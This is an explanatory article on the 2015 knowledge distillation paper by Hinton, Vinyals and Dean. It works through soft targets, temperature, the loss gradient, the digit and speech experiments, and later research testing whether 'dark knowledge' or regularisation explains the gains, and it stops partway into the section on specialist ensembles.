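# Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper on knowledge distillation: temperature and dark knowledge

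## How the method works: soft targets, temperature and the two-part loss

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network to imitate a larger one. The small network learns from the probabilities that the larger network assigns to every possible answer, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all then at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and gave it the form that researchers still start from.

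An easy way to make a machine learning system more accurate is to train several models on the same data and average their predictions, a method called an ensemble. Papamakarios (2015) explains in *Distilling Model Knowledge* that this works because the models tend to go wrong on different inputs, so the majority usually overrules any one model's mistake. By 2014 ensembles were winning almost every machine learning competition, according to *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's slides for a talk that year. But ten networks need about ten times the computation of one for every prediction, and a service such as speech recognition on phones has to answer many users without delay, whereas training can take longer. The 2015 paper compares training and deployment to the stages of an insect's life, with a larva built for feeding and an adult built for travel and reproduction, and suggests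 using one kind of model to learn and another to deploy.

Hinton and colleagues first train a large, slow model, then transfer what it has learned to a small, fast one. They call the large model the "cumbersome model" and the small one the "distilled model". Most later writers call them the teacher and the student. The teacher can be an ensemble or one very large network.

### Logits, hard targets and an earlier solution

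A network that sorts images into classes ends with one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and qᵢ is its probability. The gap between two logits determines the ratio between their probabilities (a gap of 2.3 makes one about ten times the other), so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

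Ordinary training uses hard targets, which assign probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the rest. The training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the target and q is the network's output. It is smallest when q equals p. With a hard target, only the correct class's term is nonzero. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, the loss is 0.105 whether the other 0.1 goes to "cat" or to "car", even though "cat" is the more sensible mistake.

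Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil had already compressed ensembles into single networks in 2006. They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, collected its scores, and trained a small network to reproduce them. Caruana and Jimmy Ba recalled in 2014 that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton and colleagues describe the scores as logits, while Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues use the looser term "real-valued scores" in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016).

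Ba and Caruana gave the clearest account of logit matching in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), where they trained shallow networks to copy deep ones. Their loss is the squared difference between the student's logits z and the teacher's logits v, summed over the classes and averaged over the examples. They chose logits because probabilities hide differences between unlikely classes. If a teacher gives three classes the probabilities 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻⁵ and 0.9999, a student trained on these by cross-entropy will concentrate on the third class and mostly ignore the other two. The corresponding logits are 10, 20 and 30, so the gap between the first two classes is as large as the gap between the last two.

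### Where the knowledge is

Hinton and colleagues think that researchers had neglected the idea of transferring a large network's knowledge to a small one because they tended to identify that knowledge with the network's learned parameters. This made it hard to see how the knowledge could survive a change in the network's shape. Hinton and colleagues propose a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. A second network with different parameters has the same knowledge if it computes the same mapping.

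The teacher's outputs include a probability for every wrong answer. These probabilities are a side effect of training on hard targets, and some are far larger than others. In one of the paper's examples, a network will hardly ever take a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far likelier to do that than to take the car for a carrot. In another, a teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give a different 2 the reverse. Both images have the label 2, but the teacher's outputs also show which one looks more like a 3 and which looks more like a 7.

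Hinton calls this information "dark knowledge", a phrase that comes from talks he gave in October 2014, five months before the paper appeared. The paper itself does not use it. In *Dark Knowledge*, the abstract of a talk on 2 October at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Hinton (2014) uses the phrase for knowledge that is "practically invisible in the class probabilities". He also gave a keynote with the same title at a symposium that BayLearn (2014) announced for 21 October. Other researchers soon associated the phrase with the paper, including Urban and colleagues in 2016.

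The talk also makes a bolder claim than the paper. Its abstract says that "most of the knowledge" in an ensemble lies in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers. The paper says "much of the information", and makes the claim about tasks like digit recognition, where the teacher is nearly always right and very confident. Both are empirical claims about trained networks, which the mathematics below does not establish.

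### Temperature

A soft target is the teacher's full set of class probabilities for an example. Hinton and colleagues expect soft targets to provide more information per example than hard ones and to produce gradients that vary less between examples, which would let the student learn from less data and at a higher learning rate. According to their slides, a hard target over N classes imposes at most log N bits of constraint, or two bits for four classes.

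There is an obstacle, however. If the teacher is very confident, its soft target is almost identical to the hard one, and the interesting ratios sit among numbers too small to affect the loss. The remedy is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Setting the temperature T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A higher T shrinks the gaps between logits, which makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

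The talk's slides illustrate this with a picture of a dog, for which an ensemble gives the probabilities 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, 10⁻⁶ for cow and 10⁻⁹ for car. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results softens them, and gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. At T = 2, the four square roots are 0.949, 0.316, 0.001 and 0.00003, which add up to 1.266.

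| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Cow | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.00002 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

At T = 1, a student that matched the teacher's probabilities for dog and cat exactly but swapped those for cow and car would add only about 0.000007 to its loss. By T = 5, the probability of cow is visibly higher than that of car. At T = 20, all four classes have sizeable probabilities, but those for dog and cat are now close together.

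The slide itself gives softened values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005 for the same four classes. These must be illustrative, because they add up to 0.555 and no single temperature produces them. The dog-to-cat ratio would need a T of about 5.4, the cat-to-cow ratio about 8.3, and the cow-to-car ratio exactly 3.

A single temperature also softens the targets for different pictures to very different degrees, because some pictures produce much larger logits than others. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, measured this by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, a fixed temperature gave soft targets with entropies from below 2.0 up to 4.5, so some were still nearly hard and others were close to uninformative. A completely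 even distribution would have an entropy of 4.6. Raising T from 4 to 5 for only the sharpest 5% of the training examples improved the student by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in all four teacher–student pairs they tried. These gains are small, but they show that the 2015 method can be improved by not treating every example alike.

### The two-part loss

The student learns to match the teacher on a set of examples called the transfer set. These examples can be unlabelled, as in the 2006 work, or they can be the teacher's own training data, which Hinton and colleagues found to work well. The teacher processes each example at a high temperature to produce the soft target p. If the teacher is an ensemble, one can average either its members' probabilities or their logits. Averaging the logits amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the method the slides use for the dog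 example.

The student processes the same example at the same high temperature, and the first part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. Where the correct label is available, there is a second part. It takes the same student logits, applies the softmax at T = 1, and computes the ordinary cross-entropy with the hard target. The whole loss is a weighted average:

L = (1 − w) · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)] + w · [−log q_correct(1)]

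The gradient, discussed below, explains the factor T². Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the second part of the loss than on the first. They keep the second part because a small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it is better for its errors to lean toward the correct answer.

This advice did not survive intact. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, report that a standard choice is a weight of 0.1 on the soft part, which leaves 0.9 for the hard part. They cite the 2015 paper for this choice, although the paper recommends the reverse. (The "Kullback-Leibler divergence" of their title is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's own entropy. The student cannot alter the latter, so the two losses have the same gradient.)

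After training, the student runs at T = 1, even though it learned to match the teacher at another temperature. Softening the probabilities loses no information. A student that reproduced the dog's probabilities exactly at T = 20 would have the same gaps between its logits as the teacher, so at T = 1 it would give 0.9, 0.1, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ again. The choice of training temperature therefore affects the final predictions only when the student matches the teacher imperfectly, because it determines which errors add most to the loss.

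### The gradient and its high-temperature limit

To see which errors those are, one has to look at the gradient, the quantity that tells the training procedure how far and in which direction to move each logit. Write C for the soft cross-entropy, before the factor T². Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log qⱼ = zⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

and since the teacher's probabilities sum to one,

C = −(1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ zⱼ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

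Now differentiate with respect to one student logit zᵢ. The first term contributes −pᵢ/T. The second contributes exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, times 1/T, which is qᵢ/T. Hence

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Training lowers a logit when the student's softened probability is above the teacher's, and raises it when it is below.

Next let T be large compared with all the logits. For small x, exp(x) is approximately 1 + x, so with N classes

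qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

and the same holds for pᵢ with the teacher's logits v in place of z. Hinton and colleagues now assume that both sets of logits have a mean of zero for each example. Both denominators are then simply N, the 1s cancel in the subtraction, and what remains is

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

Apart from the constant 1/(NT²), this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², the squared error of logit matching. At high temperatures, distillation therefore reduces to logit matching, which Hinton and colleagues attribute to Caruana. They call their own method more general in the sense that it includes logit matching as a special case.

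The same formula explains the T² in the loss. One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the student's logits by T. The other arises because higher temperatures push all the probabilities towards 1/N, which shrinks the difference between student and teacher. Without a correction, raising T from 5 to 10 would cut the influence of the soft targets to about a quarter of what it was. Multiplying by T² keeps their balance with the hard targets roughly constant. The slides omit this factor and include only the remark that the soft gradients are much smaller and that the authors therefore gave the hard targets less weight.

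The 1/T² scaling is exact only in the limit of high temperature. An untrained student whose logits are all zero gives each of the four classes a probability of 0.25 at every temperature. For the picture of the dog, the soft gradients on this student's cow and car logits, multiplied by T², are as follows.

| Temperature | Cow | Car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.0015 |
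| 5 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 2.41 | 1.07 |
| Limit | 1.14 | 2.87 | 1.73 |

The T² scaling is only approximate, so the values in each column are not constant. The car's scaled gradient grows almost tenfold between T = 1 and T = 20. At low temperatures the teacher's probability for "car" stays practically zero, so q − p hardly changes, the raw gradient falls as 1/T, and multiplying by T² overcorrects. Even T = 20 is not close to the high-temperature limit here. The teacher's zero-mean logit for "car" is −11.5, more than half the temperature, and exp(x) ≈ 1 + x is a poor approximation at x = −11.5/20.

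The last column matters more. At T = 1, training pushes "cow" and "car" down equally hard, to within a millionth, so the student gets almost no signal that dogs look more like cows than like cars. At T = 20, training pushes "car" down nearly twice as hard as "cow".

The zero-mean assumption turns out to matter less than one might fear. Kim and colleagues dropped it and found that in the limit, after multiplication by T², the gradient becomes

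(1/N) · [(zᵢ − mean of z) − (vᵢ − mean of v)]

So distillation makes the student match each logit's distance from the average but does not constrain the average. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, the sum of the student's logits moved further from zero as the temperature rose. Later the same year, Chen, Wang and Chen (2021) argued in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching* that the sum should not move. They infer that the logits keep their initial mean because the gradients qᵢ − pᵢ sum to zero over the classes. The gradients do sum to zero, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because training changes a network's weights and not its logits directly, and the mean can still move as the hidden layers change.

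The drift doesn't affect the student's predictions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Plain logit matching, by contrast, makes the student copy the teacher's average logit too, which Ba and Caruana saw as an advantage of their method. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, but in their view a teacher that produces one set models the example very differently from a teacher that produces the other.

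### Noise or information

If high temperatures recover logit matching, why not match the logits and forget about temperature? Hinton and colleagues answer that a lower temperature largely ignores logits far below the average, and that this may be a good thing. Recall how the teacher came by those logits. It trained on hard targets at T = 1, where the gradient on a wrong class is simply the probability that the teacher gives it. For the dog's "car" logit that is 10⁻⁹. Almost nothing in the teacher's training determined whether this probability should end up at 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹², a difference of 6.9 in the logit, and a student that works hard to reproduce it may be copying noise. (At the opposite extreme, as T approaches zero, Kim and colleagues show that all the detail disappears and the gradient registers only whether teacher and student rank the same class first.)

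On the other hand, the very negative logits may be informative. A BMW is extremely unlikely to be either a garbage truck or a carrot, but the idea of dark knowledge is that the difference between those two probabilities is worth learning. The paper treats whether to ignore these logits as an empirical question. In its digit experiments, intermediate temperatures worked well for a very small student, which the paper takes as strong evidence that ignoring the large negative logits can help. The student's limited capacity could also explain this result, since a small student might do better by concentrating on the likelier classes even if the teacher's smallest probabilities were perfectly accurate.

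## The handwritten digit experiments and later tests of dark knowledge

Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their teacher was a single network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units at each step so that the network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. They also shifted the images by up to two pixels in any direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set.

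The student had two hidden layers of 800 units and about 1.3 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 2.4 million. Trained on the correct labels alone, without dropout or shifted images, it made 146 errors. When it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20, with no other change, it made 74. The soft targets therefore removed 72 of the student's 79 extra errors relative to the teacher, or about 91%. The student was never trained on shifted images, so anything it learned about tolerating shifts must have come from the soft targets.

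The paper gives one error count for each network. A count of about 70 typically varies by roughly eight either way by chance, so the student may be as good as its teacher, but the drop from 146 to 74 is far too large to be random variation. The 146-error network had no protection against overfitting, and almost any such protection would have helped it. The comparison doesn't include a simpler technique, so it doesn't show how many of the 72 errors that distillation removed would also have disappeared with one. Much of the later dispute is about this question.

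The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units in each hidden layer, all temperatures above 8 gave fairly similar results. With 30 units per layer, which leaves about a hundredth of the teacher's parameters, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. The paper reports no error counts for these runs, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

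### Learning a digit without seeing it

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student, unlike the teacher, trained without any 3s. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of 3s, so it recognised 87% of those images.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3 was too low. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a class's logit whatever the image. Since 3 was never the right answer in the transfer set, the student had learned a bias that made 3 unlikely for every image. Raising that bias by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33, cut the total to 109 errors. Only 14 of these were on 3s, so the student now got 98.6% of 3s right, though errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

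The student could learn about 3s because the teacher gives every image a probability of being a 3. Hinton and colleagues' slides show the soft outputs for several 2s. One resembles a 1 and little else, another resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8, and a third resembles 4 and 7. To reproduce such differences across thousands of images, the student has to adjust the weights leading to its "3" output so that the output responds to the strokes that make a 2, a 5 or an 8 look like a 3. A real 3 presumably has more of these strokes than any image in the transfer set, so it produces a higher logit.

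In a harsher version of the test, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student then misclassified 47.3% of the test set, whereas a network that could answer only 7 or 8 would misclassify about 80%. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced the error to 13.2%.

In both tests, Hinton and colleagues chose the bias changes that gave the best results on the test set. Fitting one or two numbers to 10,000 images leaves little room for overfitting, but the results are best-case figures. Someone with no labelled 3s could not have chosen the value 3.5 this way.

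### Information or regularisation

Another digit result appears only in the slides. Ten networks with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, trained independently, averaged about 158 errors, and their ensemble made 143. When each network was also trained to match the group's averaged predictions, the networks averaged 126 errors and the ensemble made 120, even though none of the ten was a strong teacher.

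This fits an explanation based on dark knowledge, the information in the wrong-class probabilities. It also fits one based on regularisation, which means stopping a network from fitting its training data too closely. The slides give both explanations, describing soft targets as "a VERY good regularizer" that prevents the model from being too sure.

The missing-digit tests show that the teacher's wrong-class probabilities carry information about the classes. If the teacher had divided its leftover probability equally among the wrong classes, the eight missing digits in the second test would have had identical targets on every image, and the student could not have learned to tell a 3 from a 4. The tests don't show that this information explains the fall from 146 errors to 74, because in that experiment the student had labelled examples of every digit.

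Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, tried to separate the explanations by altering the soft targets. They trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on CIFAR-100, at a temperature of 1. They noted that part of the teacher's signal comes from the correct class alone. The gradient on that class's logit is q − 1 with a hard target and q − p with a soft one, where q and p are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the class. An example the teacher is unsure about therefore affects the student less, much as if it had a lower weight.

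They trained students in two altered ways. The first used ordinary labels, with each example weighted in proportion to the teacher's highest probability. The second used the teacher's probabilities, with the highest left in place and the rest shuffled among the other classes. The table gives the percentage test error for four networks, named by their depth and growth settings.

| Network | Teacher | Full soft targets | Shuffled wrong classes | Confidence weights only |
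|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Students with intact soft targets beat their teachers by about one percentage point on average. Students with shuffled targets kept 38% of that gain, and those with only confidence weights kept 11%. Furlanello and colleagues stress that shuffled targets still helped, so distillation does more than pass on information about particular wrong classes. But most of the gain disappeared when shuffling assigned the probabilities to the wrong classes.

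Neither reading is very secure. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second set of students that differed only in the random seed, and the smallest network scored 16.95% in one set and 17.61% in the other, a larger difference than several of the effects in the table. The experiment is also a weak test of the 2015 claim because it used T = 1, where the smallest probabilities hardly affect the loss, whether or not they are shuffled.

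### Teachers trained with smoothed labels

Hinton returned to the question in a paper on label smoothing, a common regulariser that needs no teacher. Label smoothing replaces the hard target with a mixture of the correct label and an equal probability for every class. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. If distillation helped only because its targets are soft, label smoothing should give most of the same benefit.

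In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) reported a problem they found while trying to replicate the digit result. Training the teacher with label smoothing instead of dropout reduced its test error from 0.67% to 0.59% but increased the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%.

Müller and colleagues explain this by the effect of smoothing on the teacher. Smoothing pushes the network to treat all wrong classes as equally likely, so all 2s end up about equally close to a 3. They estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image produced it. In a teacher trained on smoothed labels, this quantity fell during training until the difference revealed little more than which of the two classes the image belonged to, and most of the information about resemblances between individual images was lost.

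A second experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, compared targets that placed the same total probability on the wrong classes. Students distilled from teachers trained on hard targets beat students trained directly with label smoothing. Students distilled from teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than the directly trained students, and sometimes did worse. This is good evidence that how the probability is divided among the wrong classes matters, as well as the softness of the targets.

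It also shows the limits of the effect. An error of 0.91% is 91 misclassified digits, against 146 for the network of the same size that Hinton and colleagues trained on labels alone in 2015. The student seems to have gained most of the benefit even from a teacher that had lost much of its information about how digits resemble one another, though the comparison is rough because it spans two papers.

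Other researchers disputed the finding. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that students of smoothed teachers have a higher loss during training but similar or better accuracy on new images, and that a more accurate teacher tends to produce a better student with or without smoothing. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, trace the disagreement to temperature. In their experiments, raising the temperature made distillation from a smoothed teacher ineffective, so they recommend using a low temperature with such a teacher. This is consistent with Müller and colleagues' digit experiment, which matched logits directly and so corresponds to a very high temperature.

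### Temperatures up to 40

In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) ran the shuffling test across a much wider range, with nine temperatures from 1 to 40. They mostly used teachers pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and then fine-tuned on the task. The students trained on soft targets alone, for up to 1,024 passes through the data.

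With long training, accuracy generally rose with temperature up to about 10 and then levelled off, but the gains were modest. One student that started from random weights reached 84.2% on CIFAR-100 at T = 1 and 85.0% at T = 20. The targets look almost uniform at such temperatures. By T = 10, the teacher's highest class probability was less than 0.01 above the others, and the lowest probabilities differed by less than 0.0001.

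Frank and Davis tested whether differences this small could matter by keeping a teacher's top few probabilities and randomising which classes received the rest. They also replaced the soft targets with label smoothing of the same overall softness, in one version matched separately for each image. At high temperatures, students trained on the intact targets still performed better. This is a more direct test than Furlanello and colleagues', because it uses the temperatures that are supposed to reveal dark knowledge.

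The result depends on the teacher, however. With teachers trained from scratch on the task, T = 1 was often best. When pretrained teachers were fine-tuned for longer, their students got worse and low temperatures did as well as high ones. These teachers' predictions also became more confident, and their remaining probability spread more evenly over the wrong classes. Frank and Davis conclude that the teachers fine-tuned for longer had forgotten the class relationships they learned from ImageNet, and that those trained from scratch had never learned them. Label smoothing may have contributed, because Frank and Davis used it to fine-tune the teachers and, according to Müller and colleagues, it erases this kind of information.

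A test with birds by Frank and Davis supports the main conclusion. They made two collections of 52 classes each. Higher temperatures helped on the first, which used bird classes that also occur in ImageNet, but hurt on the second, which split generic classes such as "magpie" into species that ImageNet does not distinguish. A high temperature exposes the resemblances between classes that the teacher has learned, so it is of little use if the teacher has learned none.

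So the digit result at T = 20 does not establish a general rule. The 2015 teacher also started from random weights, and the paper reports no error count at T = 1 for students of ordinary size to compare with the 74 errors at T = 20.

### Control students

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that distillation transfers knowledge. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with two kinds of control. The first kind started from the teacher's initial weights and trained on the labels alone, with the data in a different order. The second was distilled from a uniform distribution instead of the teacher's output, which amounts to label smoothing.

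Students trained on uniform targets were often more accurate than distilled students. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, one set of independently trained students averaged 64.0% accuracy, the best distilled students 64.4%, and the best students with uniform targets 65.7%. On a set of spoken commands, the corresponding figures were 87.0%, 88.7% and 89.2%. Since a uniform distribution contains no knowledge, Mason-Williams and colleagues regard distillation mainly as data-dependent regularisation.

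When uniform targets made up 90% of the loss, however, accuracy on TinyImageNet fell to 40.0%, while distilled students with the same weighting stayed at 64.2%. A teacher's output is evidently much safer to imitate than a uniform distribution, even if uniform targets score slightly higher when their weight is well chosen.

The distilled students did become more like their teachers in many experiments. On TinyImageNet, they disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the independent students. Agreement rose most on images that the teacher got wrong, by about 12 percentage points on TinyImageNet, and Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that distillation may pass on errors more readily than correct answers. Some of this asymmetry is expected, because two good models already agree on most of the images that one of them gets right, which leaves less room for agreement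 to grow.

These experiments mostly used students as large as their teachers and a temperature of 1, so they are a poor guide to what a small student gains from softened targets. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the temperature in a smaller set of runs and found that raising it made students resemble their teachers less.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found evidence that distillation and label smoothing help on different examples. It compares them in training language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper calculates that label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where the model is overconfident, but it found that distillation helped most on hard ones. It concludes that this refutes the analogy between distillation and label smoothing. The result is evidence against treating the two as the same thing, but a regulariser that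 adapts to each example could produce the same pattern.

### Digits learned from noise

A teacher's outputs can carry hidden information that isn't about resemblances between classes, although all these tests assume otherwise. Cloud and colleagues showed this with an experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that stood for no class, and trained a student to match only those. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student then classified more than 50% of the MNIST test images correctly, where guessing would give about 10%.

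Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their networks had ten digit outputs and three extra ones. The teacher learned from labelled digits through the ten digit outputs, and its extra outputs changed only because they shared the same hidden layers. The student started with the teacher's initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs using only images of random noise. Its accuracy on real digits averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76%.

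The shared starting point is essential. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, obtained 75.2% accuracy when teacher and student had the same initial weights and 9.5% when they did not. They explain the effect with an idealised case, which can be put more simply. Suppose that the teacher takes one small training step, d = −a·g, where g is the gradient of the digit loss and a is the learning rate. Its extra outputs change by about J·d, where J contains their derivatives with respect to the weights. A student at the same starting point, trained to reduce the squared difference between those outputs and its own, takes the step b·Jᵀ·J·d, where b is its learning rate. The student's digit loss therefore changes by approximately

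g · (b·Jᵀ·J·d) = −(b/a) · |J·d|²

This can never be positive, so a student that imitates outputs unrelated to digits gets better at digits, or at least no worse. The argument fails if the two networks start from different weights, because the gap between them then mostly reflects two unrelated random draws.

Over the many steps of real training, the effect is small but persistent. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. When they removed that component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

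Dark knowledge therefore cannot consist of class similarity alone, at least when teacher and student start from the same weights. The three extra outputs do not represent classes, yet they transmit much of what the teacher has learned. Mason-Williams and colleagues' students had the same initial weights as their teachers, so this effect may explain some of the resemblance between them. The 2015 digit student could not share its teacher's initial weights, because it had 800 units per layer and its teacher had 1,200. Hinton and colleagues' explanation is therefore still needed to account for its ability to recognise 3s.

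## The speech recognition and specialist ensemble experiments

The digit task was small and nearly solved, so it could not show whether distillation would improve a real product. Hinton and colleagues tested this with a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android voice search. An acoustic model takes a short stretch of sound and estimates the probability of each small unit of speech at that moment. A decoder then produces a transcript by combining these probabilities with an estimate of which word sequences are likely.

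Frame accuracy is the percentage of frames, spaced 10 milliseconds apart, for which the model's most probable unit is correct. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript, as a percentage of the words spoken.

The speech recognition network had 8 hidden layers of 2,560 units, 14,000 output labels and about 85 million parameters. It received 26 frames at a time and predicted the label of the 21st. The training data was about 2,000 hours of spoken English, which yielded about 700 million examples. Hinton and colleagues trained ten such networks that differed only in their random initial weights, averaged their predictions, and distilled the averaged predictions into one network of the same size.

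| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 of the ensemble's 2.2 extra points of frame accuracy, or about 86%, at a tenth of the computation.

The improvement in word error rate is much less certain. The test set had 23,000 words, so a gain of 0.2 percentage points is about 46 fewer errors out of roughly 2,500. An error count of that size typically varies by about 50 by chance. All three systems transcribed the same recordings, which makes the comparison more reliable than this suggests, but the paper gives no error bars. Hinton and colleagues attribute the small gain to the networks having learned to label frames rather than to get words right.

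Hinton and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10 for speech. The paper marks the best value in bold, which appears to be 2, far below the 20 they used for digits. A likely reason is that the speech teacher was much less confident. It got almost four frames in ten wrong, so its probabilities were probably well spread out before any softening. The paper doesn't give results for the other three temperatures.

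This omission matters for the paper's only comparison with other work on speech. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Small-Size DNN with Output-Distribution-Based Criteria*, had distilled an acoustic model at Microsoft without raising the temperature. Their teacher had five layers of 2,048 units and a word error rate of 16.32%. A network with 512 units per layer had an error rate of 19.90% when trained on transcribed speech, and 18.89% when trained on the teacher's probabilities for 1,500 hours of untranscribed speech. Distillation closed 28% of the gap between the small network and the teacher. Hinton and colleagues contrast this with their own figure of more than 80%.

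The two percentages are not comparable because Microsoft's is based on word errors and Google's on frame accuracy. The Microsoft student was also much smaller than its teacher and trained without any correct labels, while Google's student was as large as each member of the ensemble and trained on both correct labels and soft targets. The comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature.

Li and colleagues also report a result that resembles the missing-digit test. They ran 600 hours of German speech through their English teacher model and trained a student model on the outputs. The student had a word error rate of 21.71% on English, though it had not been trained on any English audio.

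Chebotar and Waters's *Distilling knowledge from ensembles of neural networks for speech recognition* (2016) gave better evidence that distilling an ensemble reduces word errors. They combined two or three networks of different designs in each of five languages and tested them on 30,000 utterances per language. Distillation alone cut the word error rate by 2.4% to 6.2% relative to the best single network. A further round of training, aimed more directly at transcription errors, raised the largest reduction to 8.9%, from 11.8% to 10.7% in US Spanish. They did not raise the temperature either. The students needed a good starting point. When the British English student started from random weights instead of an ensemble member's, its error rate was 13.5%, worse than the best single network's 13.1%.

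### Training on 3% of the speech

Hinton and colleagues trained the same network on only 3% of the speech data, about 20 million examples, to show how much more information soft targets can convey than hard ones. The teacher was the single network trained on all the data.

| Training data and targets | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|
| All data, hard targets | 63.4% | 58.9% |
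| 3% of data, hard targets | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% of data, soft targets | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard targets, the network overfitted badly. Its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so Hinton and colleagues had to stop training early. With soft targets, its accuracy settled at 57.0% without early stopping, recovering 12.5 of the 14.4 points lost by using the smaller data set. According to Hinton and colleagues' slides, the network trained on soft targets was also trained on the hard targets.

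The teacher had trained on all the data, so its soft targets for the student's 3% also reflected what it had learned from the other 97%. The experiment shows that soft targets can transfer a trained network's knowledge with few examples, which is useful when a teacher already exists and the original data is unavailable or too slow to go through again. It does not show that a network can learn speech recognition from only 3% of the usual data.

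As in the digit experiment, Hinton and colleagues did not compare soft targets with another regulariser. Another regulariser might have produced some of the 12.5-point gain, but it could hardly have produced most of it, because it would add no information about the missing speech.

### Specialists for 100 million images

Distillation avoids the need to run an ensemble after training, but the ensemble still has to be trained first. Google's internal JFT dataset had 100 million images and 15,000 labels, and the company's existing network for it had taken about six months to train on many processor cores. Training several more would have taken years. Hinton and colleagues therefore kept this network as a generalist and added specialists, each focused on a group of classes that the generalist tended to confuse.

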